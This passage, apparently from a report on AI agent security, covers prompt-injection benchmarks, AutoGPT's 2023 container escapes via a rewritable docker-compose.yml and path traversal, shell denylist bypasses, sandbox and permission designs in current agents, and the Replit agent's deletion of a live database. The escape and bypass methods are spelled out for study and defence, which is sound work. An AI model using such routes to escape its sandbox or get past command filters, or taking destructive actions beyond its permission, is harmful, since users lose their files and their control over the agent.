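*INFUSE* (2026), the broadest recent comparison, reports less favorable results than the developers' own. Published in October, it tests 19 models on 40 long tasks and 56 attack scenarios, in 41,824 runs. A substantial share of the attacks changed what the agents did, and more capable models were not necessarily more robust. Classifiers designed to detect dangerous chat messages did poorly on instructions hidden in an agent's surroundings, much as Bing Chat's filter had in 2023. Models also seldom refused explicitly, so a user whose agent silently ignores a hostile page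 may not know about the attack and may send the agent to the same site again.

The most effective single defense in *INFUSE* was to strengthen the model's instructions, though the effect on performance in ordinary tasks varied by model. *AutoDojo* favors restrictions on the whole system. These findings don't necessarily conflict, since each paper compares only the defenses it tested, and stronger instructions may work well until attackers adapt to them.

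*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) audits one representative benchmark and the software that runs it, and finds four classes of defect that can distort the headline figure without causing a visible error. A difference of a few points between two defenses may therefore come from flaws in the test. The fall from 90 percent in 2023 to single digits for the best models is a much safer conclusion than any ranking of those models.

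### Checks outside the model

According to the same audit, researchers have converged on enforcing rules outside the model, after it proposes an action and before the action runs. AutoGPT's approval prompt came at the same point but relied on a person's attention. A program can apply a rule there without tiring, and because it does not need to read the hostile text, the text cannot change how it applies the rule.

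A simple rule of this kind would have stopped Positive Security's attack regardless of how the page influenced the model's output. If the user asks for a summary of a web page, the run doesn't need Python, and the program can refuse every request for it. AutoGPT's users could have approximated this rule by disabling the two Python commands before any run that only involved reading. A hostile page could still have made the agent write files to the workspace and open other web addresses, but it couldn't have made the agent start a program.

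The rule is harder to write for broader tasks. If a user asks the agent to find a fix for clean_data.py online and try it, the agent has to read strangers' pages and then run code based on them. A program that checks only the type of command can't distinguish that fix from an attack, because both are requests to run Python after visiting a website.

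## Workspace limits, Docker and the two escapes

When a rule or an approval prompt lets hostile code through, the damage depends on what the code can reach. AutoGPT had several boundaries, and which ones applied depended on how the user installed it. In June 2023 Positive Security found two ways past them that did not involve a flaw in Docker itself, which became CVE-2023-37273 and CVE-2023-37274.

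### Three boundaries

The workspace limit was a check in AutoGPT's own program, run whenever the model tried to read or write a file. A file name can include steps up to a parent folder, so a name that starts in the workspace may lead outside it. An early copy of the code therefore worked out the final location first and returned an error if it was outside the workspace.

AutoGPT's workspace check did not restrain generated Python code, because a Python program opens files through the operating system without calling the check. Shell commands, for users who had enabled them, also bypassed it. AutoGPT's early code switched to the workspace folder before running a shell command, but the command could still name any file on the computer.

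When users started AutoGPT directly on the host, the agent ran as an ordinary program with the user's own access, and only generated code ran in a container. To run a Python file, AutoGPT created a temporary container, ran the file there, collected the output and deleted the container. In the same early copy, the only host folder the container could access was the workspace, which it could read but not change. If Docker was missing, AutoGPT returned an error instead of running the file.

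This isolation made ordinary work harder. The container started from a standard Python template without extra code libraries, so a program like clean_data.py would stop with an error if it needed one. The program could read the sales figures but could not save a cleaned spreadsheet beside them, so it would have had to print the result for the agent to save with a file command. The isolation was also incomplete. The early code left on the container's internet connection, which Docker supplies by default, so a hostile program could still have sent the contents of the workspace to an outsider.

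When AutoGPT was installed with Docker, the whole agent ran inside a container. AutoGPT detected this and ran Python files directly in the same container. The container isolated the agent and the generated code from the host, but not from each other.

Suppose a web page tricks the model into trying to overwrite a picture in the user's photo folder. If the model uses write_to_file, the workspace check blocks the write. If it writes a Python program to do it instead, the check doesn't apply, and the photos are safe only because the program runs in a container that has no access to them.

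### What generated code could reach

Docker can read a container's settings, including the list of host folders it may use, from a text file called docker-compose.yml. The differences between the Docker installations came from this list. The table combines Auto-GPT's setup instructions, the early copy of the code and Positive Security's findings, so details may differ for a particular version.

| Installation | Where Python code ran | What the code could reach |
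|---|---|---|
| Docker, with the settings file from the official instructions | In the agent's container | The workspace, data and log folders on the host; the agent's own files in the container; the OpenAI key |
| Docker, with the settings file from the code repository, before 0.4.3 | In the agent's container | The whole project folder on the host, including the settings file; the OpenAI key |
| Docker, with "vanilla" commands and no settings file | In the agent's container | The whole project folder on the host; the OpenAI key |
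| Directly on the host, with Docker available | In a temporary container | The workspace, but not the OpenAI key |
| Directly on the host, without Docker | Nowhere | Nothing, because AutoGPT did not run it |

Positive Security found it ironic that AutoGPT isolated generated code better when installed without Docker than with it. The installation without Docker ran the code in a temporary container, where a hostile program had no OpenAI key to steal and no interesting files to read outside the workspace. The Docker installation ran it in the agent's own container, where the program could reach both the key and the agent.

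The remark applies only to Python code. The Docker installation was safer for most other things AutoGPT did. Without it, shell commands ran on the host with no sandbox, and a mistake in AutoGPT's file handling could damage any file the user could change.

Running the agent in one container and each generated program in a fresh one would have been better than either arrangement. AutoGPT did not offer this, possibly because a container usually needs extensive power over the host to start another container, which defeats much of the purpose of isolating the agent.

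AutoGPT's treatment of Python was still cautious for its time. AutoGen (2024), a toolkit for building agents, made Docker the default for running generated code only in January of that year. Until then it ran the code wherever the toolkit was running, often on the user's own computer, and its developers acknowledged that new users in particular could easily overlook the risk. The new default does not apply when AutoGen already runs in a container, where generated code shares the agent's environment as it did in AutoGPT.

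### CVE-2023-37273

The official instructions told Docker users to create docker-compose.yml themselves from a short text that shared three folders with the container. The code repository contained a different docker-compose.yml, which shared the whole project folder, including the file itself. In the advisory, Auto-GPT's developers write that the file "mounts itself into the docker container without write protection", so programs in the container could change it.

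Code inside the container could therefore change the container's own limits. The change took effect only when the user next started AutoGPT, because Docker read the configuration file at startup. The new settings could then give an attacker control of the host. The approval prompt could not catch this step because it covered commands in the agent loop, and the user started the program outside the loop. Positive Security considered the restart a minimal requirement, and people normally restart a program that has stopped.

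The flaw affected all versions before 0.4.3, but only for people who used the repository's settings file, and only after hostile code had run. Positive Security noted that running AutoGPT from a copy of the repository went against the official instructions, but thought some users, especially developers, probably did so.

The instructions made this mistake easy. They listed Docker and Git, the tool for copying a repository, as separate ways to set up AutoGPT, but then gave one shared section on running it with Docker. A user who copied the repository and then followed that section would have used the riskier file without learning that there were two. In a later edition, AutoGPT's developers present copying the repository as a separate setup for people who want to change the code.

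The fix added two lines to the settings file that make docker-compose.yml and the Dockerfile, which holds the instructions for building the container, read-only inside the container. Anyone who couldn't upgrade could add the same lines by hand. The rest of the project folder stayed shared, so the official file, with its three folders, still gave better separation.

The fix did not help people who used the "vanilla" commands, because these share the whole project folder without using docker-compose.yml. The developers introduced the commands with "If you dare", and the later edition still lists them.

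### CVE-2023-37274

The other escape affected people who ran AutoGPT directly on the host, where generated code was better isolated. It came with a new command, execute_python_code, which erik-megarad (2023) proposed on 5 June in *Add command for directly executing python code*. According to the proposal, the agent often wanted to run Python and usually took three turns to do it, first trying to run a file that probably didn't exist, then writing the file, then running it. The new command took one turn, which erik-megarad estimated made most tasks more than 200 percent more efficient. The developers accepted it four days later, after one new automated test and a few manual runs, such as asking for a square root.

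The model supplied the code and a file name. AutoGPT saved the code under that name and ran it in the temporary container. The container isolated only the execution, because AutoGPT ran on the host and saved the file with the user's access. In the advisory, AutoGPT's developers explain that the command did not check the name. A name that led up to parent folders could therefore place the code outside the workspace and overwrite any .py file there. Security researchers call this kind of flaw a path traversal.

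AutoGPT's own program consisted of such files. If hostile code replaced one of them, the replacement would run on the host, outside the container, the next time the user started AutoGPT, even though the container itself worked correctly.

The approval prompt displayed the file name along with the code, so the user could have seen the problem there. But few people would study the name of a temporary file when the code is also on the screen. After the developers accepted the command, one of them asked why its author had named the argument "basename" rather than "filename". A base name is the last part of a file's address, without any folders. The model was supposed to supply only that, as the argument's name indicated, but the program did not enforce this.

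The flaw affected versions 0.4.1 and 0.4.2, and the developers fixed it in 0.4.3. Positive Security's overview of the flaws gives a range that starts at 0.4.0, but its text and the advisory both name 0.4.1 and 0.4.2, and the vulnerable command did not exist before 0.4.1. OSV's *CVE-2023-37274* (2023) wrongly lists ten older releases that lacked the command and omits 0.4.2, which had it. OSV's list for the other escape also omits 0.4.2, so a user who checked the lists could have concluded that 0.4.2 was safe from both.

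The developers suggested that people who could not upgrade run AutoGPT in a virtual machine, or anywhere else that damage to files would not matter. This limited the harm but left the flaw in place, unlike the two added lines for CVE-2023-37273. Turning the command off should also have worked, since the flaw was only in that command, but the advisory doesn't mention this option.

### Files that run later

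In both escapes, AutoGPT let code or text from the model change a file that would run, or configure a container, at the next start, so the boundary held only until then. Developers of current agents have to guard against the same risk. Anthropic warns in its Claude Code documentation that a sandboxed session may be able to write to the folders that hold the agent's own settings. Settings planted there can take effect outside the sandbox when the user next starts the program.

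Anthropic's sandbox software blocks some of these files by default, including the scripts Git runs automatically and the shell's startup files. Users have to block others themselves. On Linux, the software compiles its list of blocked files only at launch, so the list omits files created later in the session. Anthropic therefore advises users to review writable folders after an unattended run. AutoGPT's users had no such advice, though checking docker-compose.yml before restarting would have exposed the first escape.

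### What the severity scores measure

GitHub rates CVE-2023-37273 at 8.1 out of 10, according to OSV's *CVE-2023-37273* (2023), and CVE-2023-37274 at 7.5. Both scores are rated high severity. NVD's *CVE-2023-37273 Detail* and *CVE-2023-37274 Detail* include no score from NVD's own analysts.

The effects of these flaws spread beyond the vulnerable program, so the scoring system calculates their scores as 1.08 × (exploitability + impact), rounded up to one decimal place. Exploitability reflects how easy the attack is, and impact reflects how much it can damage confidentiality, data integrity and system availability.

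| | Exploitability | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-37273 | 1.47 | 5.97 | 8.1 |
| CVE-2023-37274 | 0.84 | 6.05 | 7.5 |

The file-name flaw has a slightly larger impact than the container escape, because GitHub expects it to cause a full loss of availability rather than a limited one. It scores lower overall only because GitHub judged the attack more complex. At the same complexity, it would score 8.2.

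GitHub also rated both attacks as local, meaning that the attacker starts with some access to the machine. This fits the escapes taken alone, since each begins with code that is already running or about to run. But Positive Security's demonstration began with a web page, and the researchers needed no account on the victim's computer. Scoring the container escape as the end of that longer attack, with the other ratings unchanged, would give 9.6. Treating the attack as complex, because the researchers needed a day to make their page reliable, lowers this to 8.2.

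### From report to advisory

Positive Security dates each step of the disclosure, and the proposal for the new command and the NVD records supply two more dates.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 June | Positive Security starts testing AutoGPT |
| 9 June | The developers accept execute_python_code into the project's code |
| 14 June | Positive Security reports the code execution, the container escape and the control codes in the terminal |
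| 19 June | The developers release 0.4.1 and 0.4.2, which contain the file-name flaw |
| 20 June | Positive Security reports the file-name flaw |
| 21 June | The developers merge a fix for the file-name flaw |
| 26 June | The developers merge a fix for the container escape |
| 28 June | The developers release 0.4.3 |
| 29 June | Positive Security publishes its findings |
| 10 July | The project's security advisories appear |
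| 13 July | NVD publishes the CVE records |

The releases of 19 June, five days after the first report, left the container escape open and added a second one. The developers then worked quickly, especially for a project less than three months old. They fixed the file-name flaw within a day of hearing about it, and a fix for the container escape reached users two weeks after the report. The researchers had sent their first report through the project's contact form and to the founder's email address. The project did not open a security channel on its Discord server until 20 June.

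The developers were slower to tell users. Auto-GPT's release notes describe 0.4.3 as a maintenance release, and none of the highlights concerns security. Both fixes appear further down in a long list of changes, one under the title "Fix up Python execution commands", which doesn't indicate that it closes a way onto the user's computer. The developers may have kept quiet to give people time to update, as projects sometimes do. But Positive Security published a full account the next day, so for eleven days anyone could read how the escapes worked while the project had no advisory telling users to upgrade.

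### Letting the boundary decide

AutoGPT's boundaries worked separately from its approval prompt, so a user who had put the agent in a container still had to answer a prompt for every command. The container only limited the damage from a wrong answer.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) introduced a sandbox for Claude Code that combines isolation with approval prompts. Commands that stay inside the sandbox run without a prompt, and the agent asks the user only when a command tries to reach something outside. The operating system enforces the limits, which also apply to any program a command starts. Sandboxed commands can change files only in the project folder. Their internet traffic passes through a separate program that allows approved websites and asks the user about new ones.

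With this arrangement, the user could let the agent run clean_data.py any number of times. A prompt would appear if the program tried to contact an unfamiliar website. The user could answer it without being able to read Python, because cleaning a spreadsheet gives the program no reason to contact such a site.

Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84 percent in its internal use. The company does not say how many employees or tasks the figure covers, and a count of prompts doesn't measure safety. Fewer prompts did not lead to better answers in Yan's experiment, so the sandbox probably helps more through its limits than by making users pay more attention to the remaining prompts.

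Those limits have to cover both files and the network. A hijacked agent with unrestricted network access could send out any secret file it can read, and one with unrestricted file access could change the system to escape the sandbox and regain network access. AutoGPT's temporary container restricted only file access.

### What a sandbox cannot replace

A sandbox does not prevent harm from the actions it permits. If clean_data.py overwrites the only copy of the sales figures, it stays inside the project folder and breaks no rule. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives the example of a request to delete all temporary files in a project. Whether this is safe depends on how the user works, which can't be determined from a list of permitted folders. A backup or a question to the user would help here, while a stricter boundary would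 also block the same action when it is useful.

Data can also leave through a connection that the user has allowed. Anthropic's current documentation warns that any sandbox with internet access can leak what the agent is able to read, although the 2025 announcement claimed that sandboxing leaves even a successful prompt injection "fully isolated". Secrets are therefore safest outside the sandbox. In the version of Claude Code that runs on Anthropic's servers, the password-like token for the user's GitHub account stays outside. A separate program checks each request, for example that it changes only the agreed branch of the project, and then attaches the token. AutoGPT's Docker installation, by contrast, put the OpenAI key in the same container as the generated code.

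Some of an agent's tools may also lie outside the boundary. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, but the agent's file tools run directly on the host, as AutoGPT's file commands did when only generated code ran in a container. Anthropic considers this sandbox insufficient for unattended work and tells users to run bypass mode only with the whole program inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox software. It also recommends a boundary for auto mode but doesn't require one, because a classifier still reviews each action. A virtual machine gives the strongest separation because it has its own operating system kernel, while containers share the host's.

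Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent systems in use as of April 2026 and found that 16 let users limit what the agent can reach and 15 ask for approval during a run, so at least ten do both. Adoption is better evidence of what companies find practical than of what protects people. The researchers criticize both methods. Strict limits, such as a container without internet access, get in the way of ordinary work, so users loosen them. Each "always allow" expands what the agent can reach, and none of the systems offers a principled way to narrow it again.

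A sandbox protects only as well as it is configured. Wang and colleagues trace the Replit coding agent's deletion of a live database, during a development task in July 2025, to sandbox settings that allowed changes to the live system. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which argues for firm technical limits over prompts alone, has had to revise its designs after failures at the boundaries and along permitted routes out of them. In 2026, agents under test also reached external systems through misconfigured boundaries.

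## Lists of allowed and forbidden commands

A command list determines whether a command may start, while a sandbox limits what the command can affect once it is running. An allowlist contains the commands that may run, and a denylist contains those that may not. The user decides once, usually before the run, and a program applies that decision to every command. This avoids approval fatigue, but it works only if the program can tell from a command what it will do. That is hard for shell commands because the shell can start any installed program.

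### AutoGPT's shell settings

Shell access in AutoGPT was off by default. Users who turned it on could control it with a denylist or an allowlist, and AutoGPT's configuration page gives the denylist as the default. The denylist initially contained only sudo and su, which run commands with another account's rights, usually the administrator's. The allowlist was initially empty, so users who chose it had to add programs first.

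The default denylist's two entries mainly protected the operating system. They did not block commands that deleted the user's own photographs or sent a private document to a stranger, because neither action requires administrator rights.

AutoGPT's lists also didn't reduce the number of approval prompts. They applied in addition to the prompt, so a forbidden command would fail even after the user typed "y". In continuous mode, which skipped the approval prompt, the list was the last check on a shell command before it ran.

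### Why the text of a command is not enough

The lists worked by matching text, but a shell line is a small program, and the shell works out its meaning only when it runs the line. One line can run several programs in sequence or pass the output of one to another. For example, AutoGPT's model might propose a line that changes to the folder with the sales figures, runs clean_data.py there and saves a report. A check of only the beginning of the line would cover the harmless change of folder but not the script.

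A program can also have several names. The shell accepts a short name or the program's full location on the disk, which can be written in more than one way. These names all run the same program, but they are different strings when compared with a list.

Even a filter that parsed command lines perfectly would have trouble with programs that do many jobs. Putting Python on the allowlist permits everything Python can do, while putting it on the denylist blocks harmless tasks, such as cleaning up a spreadsheet, along with attacks.

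Positive Security reported the weakness in the lists to AutoGPT's maintainers on 20 June 2023, nine days before publishing its other findings. The researchers saw no easy fix, because a reliable check would have required AutoGPT to give up the complex shell lines it needed to make full use of the model's commands. They considered the lists somewhat helpful for discouraging the agent from using certain commands, but warned users not to rely on them against malicious intent. This distinction is sensible, because a model that uses a forbidden command by mistake will probably write it in the usual form, which the list covers, while an attacker who knows the list can choose a form that isn't on it.

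### Two advisories in 2024

The weakness returned a year later in two CVE records, both in the category of command injection.

| | CVE-2024-1881 | CVE-2024-6091 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 6 June 2024 | 11 September 2024 |
| Affected version | 0.5.0, up to but not including 0.5.1 | 0.5.1 |
| What the check missed | Everything after the first word of the line | Other spellings of a forbidden program's location |
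| Severity | 9.8 (NIST), 8.8 (huntr.dev) | 9.8 |

According to NVD's *CVE-2024-1881 Detail*, AutoGPT checked only the first word of a shell line against either list. The description gives 5.1.0 as the first safe version, but this is almost certainly a mistake, since the record's list of affected software gives 0.5.1. Versions before 0.5.0 fall outside the listed range but were not necessarily safe, because in 2023 Positive Security had marked its own finding about the lists as present in all versions.

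NVD's *CVE-2024-6091 Detail* (2024) names version 0.5.1, which fixed the previous flaw, and describes a denylist that blocked a program under the names the user had listed, but not when the command gave its location in a slightly different form. The user had followed the setting correctly and had listed the program by both its short name and its location. OpenCVE (2024), a public tracker of such records, shows no fix from the developers, but NVD links to a change in AutoGPT's code that it labels as a patch. Neither description names a release that contains the change.

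Both scores of 9.8 are close to the maximum of 10 and higher than those of the two escapes of 2023. NIST, the US standards institute that runs NVD, scored the first flaw differently from huntr.dev, the bug-reporting platform that assigned both CVE numbers. Huntr.dev assumed that the attacker needs some access rights, and NIST did not. Both assumed that the attack requires no action from the user, which is true in continuous mode but not in AutoGPT's default mode, where someone had to approve the command line. Counting this approval would lower NIST's score from 9.8 to 8.8.

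The scores also don't reflect that either flaw mattered only if the user had turned on the shell. OpenCVE estimates the probability that attackers will exploit CVE-2024-6091 at below 1 percent and doesn't mark it as known to have been exploited. The flaws were serious for the few people who had enabled the shell and trusted the list, but didn't matter to most other users.

In a later guide, AutoGPT's developers recommend disabling commands by removing the component that provides them. An agent without the shell component can't submit shell lines, so there are none to read, but it also loses the useful shell commands.

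### Forgetting an entry

Forgetting an entry is more dangerous in a denylist than in an allowlist. A harmful command missing from a denylist will run, and the user may learn about the gap only from the damage. When an allowlist omits a harmless command, the command is blocked or causes an extra prompt, so the user notices and adds it.

Denylists in real use have many such gaps. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, tested 1,709 denylists that developers published on GitHub and found that between 69.0 and 98.6 percent couldn't fully block the operations they were evidently meant to block. Some developers didn't know the less common commands, while others deliberately left out a program because it also had good uses. Closing the gaps would have meant adding 217 commands on average, far more than most people would write or maintain.

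The range is wide because it is hard to know what the writer of a list meant to block. Chen and Lin inferred the purpose from the entries themselves and tested only file operations. They also assumed an attacker who knows the list and controls what the agent proposes, so the figures don't predict how often a confused model would get past a list.

Writing a denylist can reduce protection. The Warp terminal's *Permissions and profiles* warns that a user's own denylist replaces the built-in one, which covers deletion, downloads and other risky commands. If a user adds a single entry without copying the defaults, the list contains only that entry.

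Allowlists are safer than denylists only if their entries are narrow. A broad rule, like those many Claude Code users have written, is worse than a missing denylist entry because it allows every case at once.

### How current tools apply rules

Most current agents combine the two lists with a middle category for commands that need the user's approval. Agents differ in which rule takes priority when a command matches several. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that a more specific rule gets no preference. If a user forbids all commands of a cloud service's program but allows one that only lists files, Claude Code blocks the listing too.

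OpenCode, an open-source programming agent, applies the last matching rule instead, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents. A later rule can therefore make an exception to an earlier ban, but a carelessly placed one can cancel the ban. The same rules can protect a user in one tool and not in the other.

Docker has also built an agent, and its rules are a direct response to the problem of lines with several commands. Docker's *Shell Tool* describes how the agent labels every shell command as safe, destructive or unknown. The safe label covers familiar commands that only read information. A line that combines several commands never matches the safe list, even if each part would be safe by itself. The agent's safety mode then determines what each label leads to:

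| Mode | Safe | Destructive or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Asks | Asks |
| Balanced | Runs | Asks |
| Restricted | Runs | Refuses without asking |
| Autonomous | Runs | Runs |

Docker's agent classifies ordinary scripts as unknown unless they contain an operation it recognizes as destructive. It would therefore ask for approval before running clean_data.py in balanced mode and refuse to run it in restricted mode, which Docker intends for unattended runs. AutoGPT 0.5.0 would have checked only the first word of a combined line and let it through, while Docker's agent asks for approval because the line combines commands. This also leads to more prompts for harmless lines. A user's own permission rules take priority over the mode, so a broad allow rule can bypass these checks.

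Users of Copilot CLI, GitHub's programming agent for the terminal, can allow or deny individual shell commands and, for the version-control program Git, individual operations such as publishing changes. Denials override every other setting, including the option that allows all tools. A user can therefore allow everything except deletion and publishing, but this is a denylist and has the gaps Chen and Lin describe.

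Copilot CLI's users can also create a rule by answering a prompt. Besides "yes" and "no", they can approve a tool for the rest of the session. GitHub gives the example of a request to delete one file. A user who chooses the broader answer also approves every later use of the deletion command in that session, including one that empties the whole folder. Similarly, "y -3" in AutoGPT approved two commands that the user had not seen.

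OpenCode is designed to keep such grants narrow. It parses the structure of each shell line instead of treating it as plain text, and it uses a dictionary of about 130 entries to determine how much of the command an "always allow" covers. For example, permanent approval of a Git commit covers further commits but not Git's other functions. OpenCode also requests approval when a file command leads outside the project folder. However, *Harness Engineering* notes that it has no operating-system isolation, so nothing stops a command whose effects the analysis fails to recognize.

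### Rules about text and rules about effects

Better analysis of a command's text predicts its effect more accurately, but not perfectly. In *ParseGap*, Li (2026) tested eight current programming agents and found that all their checkers approved some commands that then broke the policy, partly because the checker and the shell interpret the line separately. Li also counted 171 public advisories about bypassed shell approvals between July 2025 and October 2026, 113 of them for one agent, OpenClaw.

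Li's remedy, ShellPlan, interprets a command line once, checks the result and runs exactly that, without handing the text to a shell. Like the approval cards of Kodathala and colleagues, it ties a decision to the action that follows. In Li's benchmark of ten models, 62 of 90 attacks succeeded without ShellPlan and none succeeded with it. The agents completed 74 of 100 harmless tasks with ShellPlan, down from 93, because it accepts only a restricted part of the shell's language. Smaller models accounted for most of the lost tasks, and the six strongest completed all their standard development tasks. Positive Security described this compromise in 2023, in which a check can be sound if the agent gives up some of the shell. Newer models seem to cope with the restriction better.

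Rules can also miss effects that don't appear in the command line. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) lists fifteen ways in which a coding agent working on a research program could still obtain a part of it that the agent was not supposed to see. In one of them, the agent runs an allowed build command, and the build instructions read the protected file. The rules match a command and a path, and neither looks wrong here. A container can avoid the problem by denying the agent's account access to the file. The author made this classification alone, for one project's settings, so it illustrates the gap but doesn't measure it.

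GitHub acknowledges this limit in Copilot CLI, which looks for file paths and web addresses in the text of shell commands. It warns that the tool may miss paths inside complex commands and doesn't detect addresses stored in files that a command reads. It recommends a sandbox for users who allow everything. Cognition goes further in the Autonomous mode of its coding agent Devin, which runs shell commands without a prompt because a sandbox limits what they can touch. Direct file edits still trigger a prompt because Devin's editing tools work outside the sandbox.

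### Rules that users write themselves

Programmers can learn what a command name means, but most people would rather write rules about spending money or deleting things. In Yan's experiment, the 35 people who wrote standing rules of this kind blocked fewer of the agent's unrequested actions than the people who reviewed each action by hand.

The 95 percent confidence interval for that gap is 8.1 to 32.1 percentage points. The rule-writers also blocked 14.5 points less than the group helped by a model, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Completion of required actions stayed high in all three groups. The rules led to fewer prompts but saved only about 13 seconds after counting the time spent writing them, and that estimate is too uncertain to rule out a loss of time.

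Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment. The difference was larger, 25.0 points, when the analysis included only the first, randomly assigned participants, so the later recruits don't explain the result.

Because most of the rules said "ask", only 26 settled anything in advance, 16 with "never" and 10 with "allow". Dividing Yan's counts between private information and the other three categories shows why a firm rule was easier to make in one area than in the others:

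| | Private information | Spending, sending and deleting |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that said "never" | 10 | 6 |
| Unrequested actions these rules blocked | 20 | 11 |
| Required actions these rules blocked | 0 | 11 |
| Unrequested actions that ran under "allow" | 4 | 11 |
| Unrequested actions approved at a prompt | 32 of 46 | 101 of 153 |

For private information, "never" was a perfect rule, because none of the day's tasks required any. In the other categories, the six "never" rules blocked as many required actions as unrequested ones. A rule against spending money, for example, blocks both the lounge pass and the ride to the airport. Participants didn't know in advance what the tasks would require, so "ask" was a reasonable choice even where "never" wouldn't have blocked anything they needed.

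If the 23 people who chose "ask" for private information had chosen "never", the group would have blocked 129 of its 245 unrequested actions (53 percent) instead of 97 (40 percent). That would have matched the group helped by a model, but not the people who judged every action, who blocked more. Yan suggests narrower rules based on repeated decisions, such as allowing messages to a person the user has already approved and asking about new recipients.

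A rule about consequences works only if the system can recognize an action's consequences. In the experiment, Yan had assigned every action to a category beforehand. In a working version, a language model chose the category from each tool's name, description and input format. With a simulated "never" rule, this method let through 14 percent of the tools it should have stopped and blocked 4 percent of those it should have allowed. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the share wrongly let through to 11 percent but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7 percent. Yan didn't test deliberately misleading descriptions and concludes that the method isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

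Participants' answers also changed over time. Before the simulated day began, they said what they would want in eight similar situations. In 56 cases, someone answered "never" to a situation, chose "ask" as the general rule, and later got a prompt about a similar situation. They approved the action in 24 of those cases. Some may have had good reasons to reconsider, and the study can't show which. But a "never" rule would have stopped all 24 actions, while the prompt let people change their minds just as the agent was asking for approval.

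## What later agents kept and what they replaced

AutoGPT asked its user to approve every command unless the user had turned approval off. Claude Code and Codex still have approval prompts, but by default a classifier reviews most commands in Claude Code, and a sandbox contains them in Codex. GitHub's Copilot CLI is closer to AutoGPT and asks the user. All three also have a setting that runs everything without asking, like AutoGPT's continuous mode.

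### Defaults in four agents

The table compares AutoGPT in 2023 with these three agents in 2026. The Claude Code entries come mostly from Anthropic's documentation page *Permission modes*, as of November. The Codex entries come from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and related documentation from May and June. Most of the Copilot entries come from GitHub's guide to autonomous work, as of June. Codex and Copilot CLI may have changed since then.

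| | AutoGPT | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Copilot CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Asks before every command | A classifier reviews most commands | Runs commands in a sandbox and asks before going beyond it | Asks before actions that need permission |
| Standing permission | "y -N"; a list of allowed or forbidden shell commands | Allow, ask and deny rules | Trusted commands, saved rules, extra writable folders | Allow and deny options; approval for the rest of a session |
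| Sandbox | Optional container; workspace limit on file commands | Available for shell commands, whatever the permission mode | On by default, usually limited to the project folder, with no internet access | GitHub recommends one to users who allow everything |
| Bypass mode | --continuous | --dangerously-skip-permissions | danger-full-access removes the sandbox; another option removes the prompts too | --allow-all, also called --yolo |
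| Warning | "NOT recommended" | "should not be used outside of isolated environments" | For use "only when you want Codex to act with full access" | The agent may "make any changes it deems necessary to complete the task" |

OpenAI describes Codex's sandbox and its approval policy as two layers. The sandbox limits what a command can do, and the policy determines when Codex has to ask first. AutoGPT had both layers, but users had to set up the container themselves, and the prompt appeared whether or not a command could do any damage. A Codex user can set the approval policy to "never" and keep the sandbox, so the agent works without interruptions but still can't change files outside the sandbox.

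The warnings differ in how much they help. AutoGPT's developers named the dangers of continuous mode but gave no condition for using it safely. Anthropic's March announcement of auto mode gives a condition that a user can check. OpenAI's warning is nearly circular, since someone who chooses full access presumably wants the agent to have it. GitHub adds that the changes can include altering and deleting files.

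Anthropic and OpenAI also put the words "dangerously" and "danger" into some of their option names, whereas AutoGPT's "--continuous" sounded harmless. But users can avoid the alarming names, because Claude Code also accepts a mode called bypassPermissions, which can be saved as the default, and Codex accepts --yolo. Anthropic reported in August that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, and many of those sessions may have been started by users who never typed the warning.

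A more solid change limits who can turn off the protection. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, settings stored in a project's folder can't start a session in bypass mode. This rule prevents one version of the problem behind AutoGPT's container escape, which depended on a settings file that hostile code could rewrite. However, someone who has chosen manual mode can still lose the approval prompts by opening a stranger's project. If the project's settings specify auto mode, Claude Code in a terminal ignores that setting, but it also ignores the user's own default and uses the built-in one, which is now auto mode.

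Not every maker chose a stronger default. Aider, another programming agent, has no sandbox at all, according to Wang and colleagues.

### Copilot's autopilot mode

In autopilot mode, Copilot CLI works through a task until it judges the task complete, runs into a problem it can't get past, or reaches an optional limit on the number of continuations. The user can also stop it with Ctrl + C. AutoGPT's continuous mode had the same manual stop and a similar optional limit.

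The approval prompt was AutoGPT's only regular pause. Continuous mode removed it, which let the agent keep working without the user and do anything its environment permitted. GitHub's Copilot CLI controls these separately. It normally pauses to get permission for an action and to get the user's next instruction. The --allow-all option removes the first pause, autopilot removes the second, and a user can turn on either without the other.

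GitHub steers people toward using autopilot with full permissions. A user who enters autopilot without having granted them can choose "Enable all permissions (recommended)", continue with limited permissions, or cancel. With limited permissions, Copilot refuses every request that would have needed approval, so the run is safer but may fail partway through. GitHub says it recommends full permissions because they give the best results.

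AutoGPT's developers had written "NOT recommended" beside the equivalent setting. GitHub recommends full permissions to help the agent finish the task, which makes sense inside a container but is poor advice on a laptop full of personal files. GitHub doesn't mention this difference in the three choices, although elsewhere it tells users who allow everything to work in a sandbox. Typing the command for full permissions a second time doesn't withdraw them, so a user who grants them for one awkward step has granted them for the rest of the session.

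GitHub advises people to keep autopilot for well-defined tasks and to agree on a plan first. A cautious user could also allow only the needed tools beforehand and then choose limited permissions. That would work well for a run that only reads and summarizes files, but the spreadsheet task would require allowing Python, which would in effect allow nearly everything else.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

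Anthropic instead reduced approval prompts by letting a model decide whether to approve actions. *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature in March 2026 as a research preview for Team customers and recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. By November it was the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code. Scripted runs, where nobody is present to answer prompts, start in manual mode, and Claude Code refuses any action that would need approval unless a rule or another program approves it.

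An action passes through several checks. In the spreadsheet example, they work like this:

1. Before Claude reads a web page, a file or a command's output, a program on Anthropic's servers scans it for attempts to hijack the agent. If the scan finds something suspicious, it adds a warning, and Claude still receives the text.
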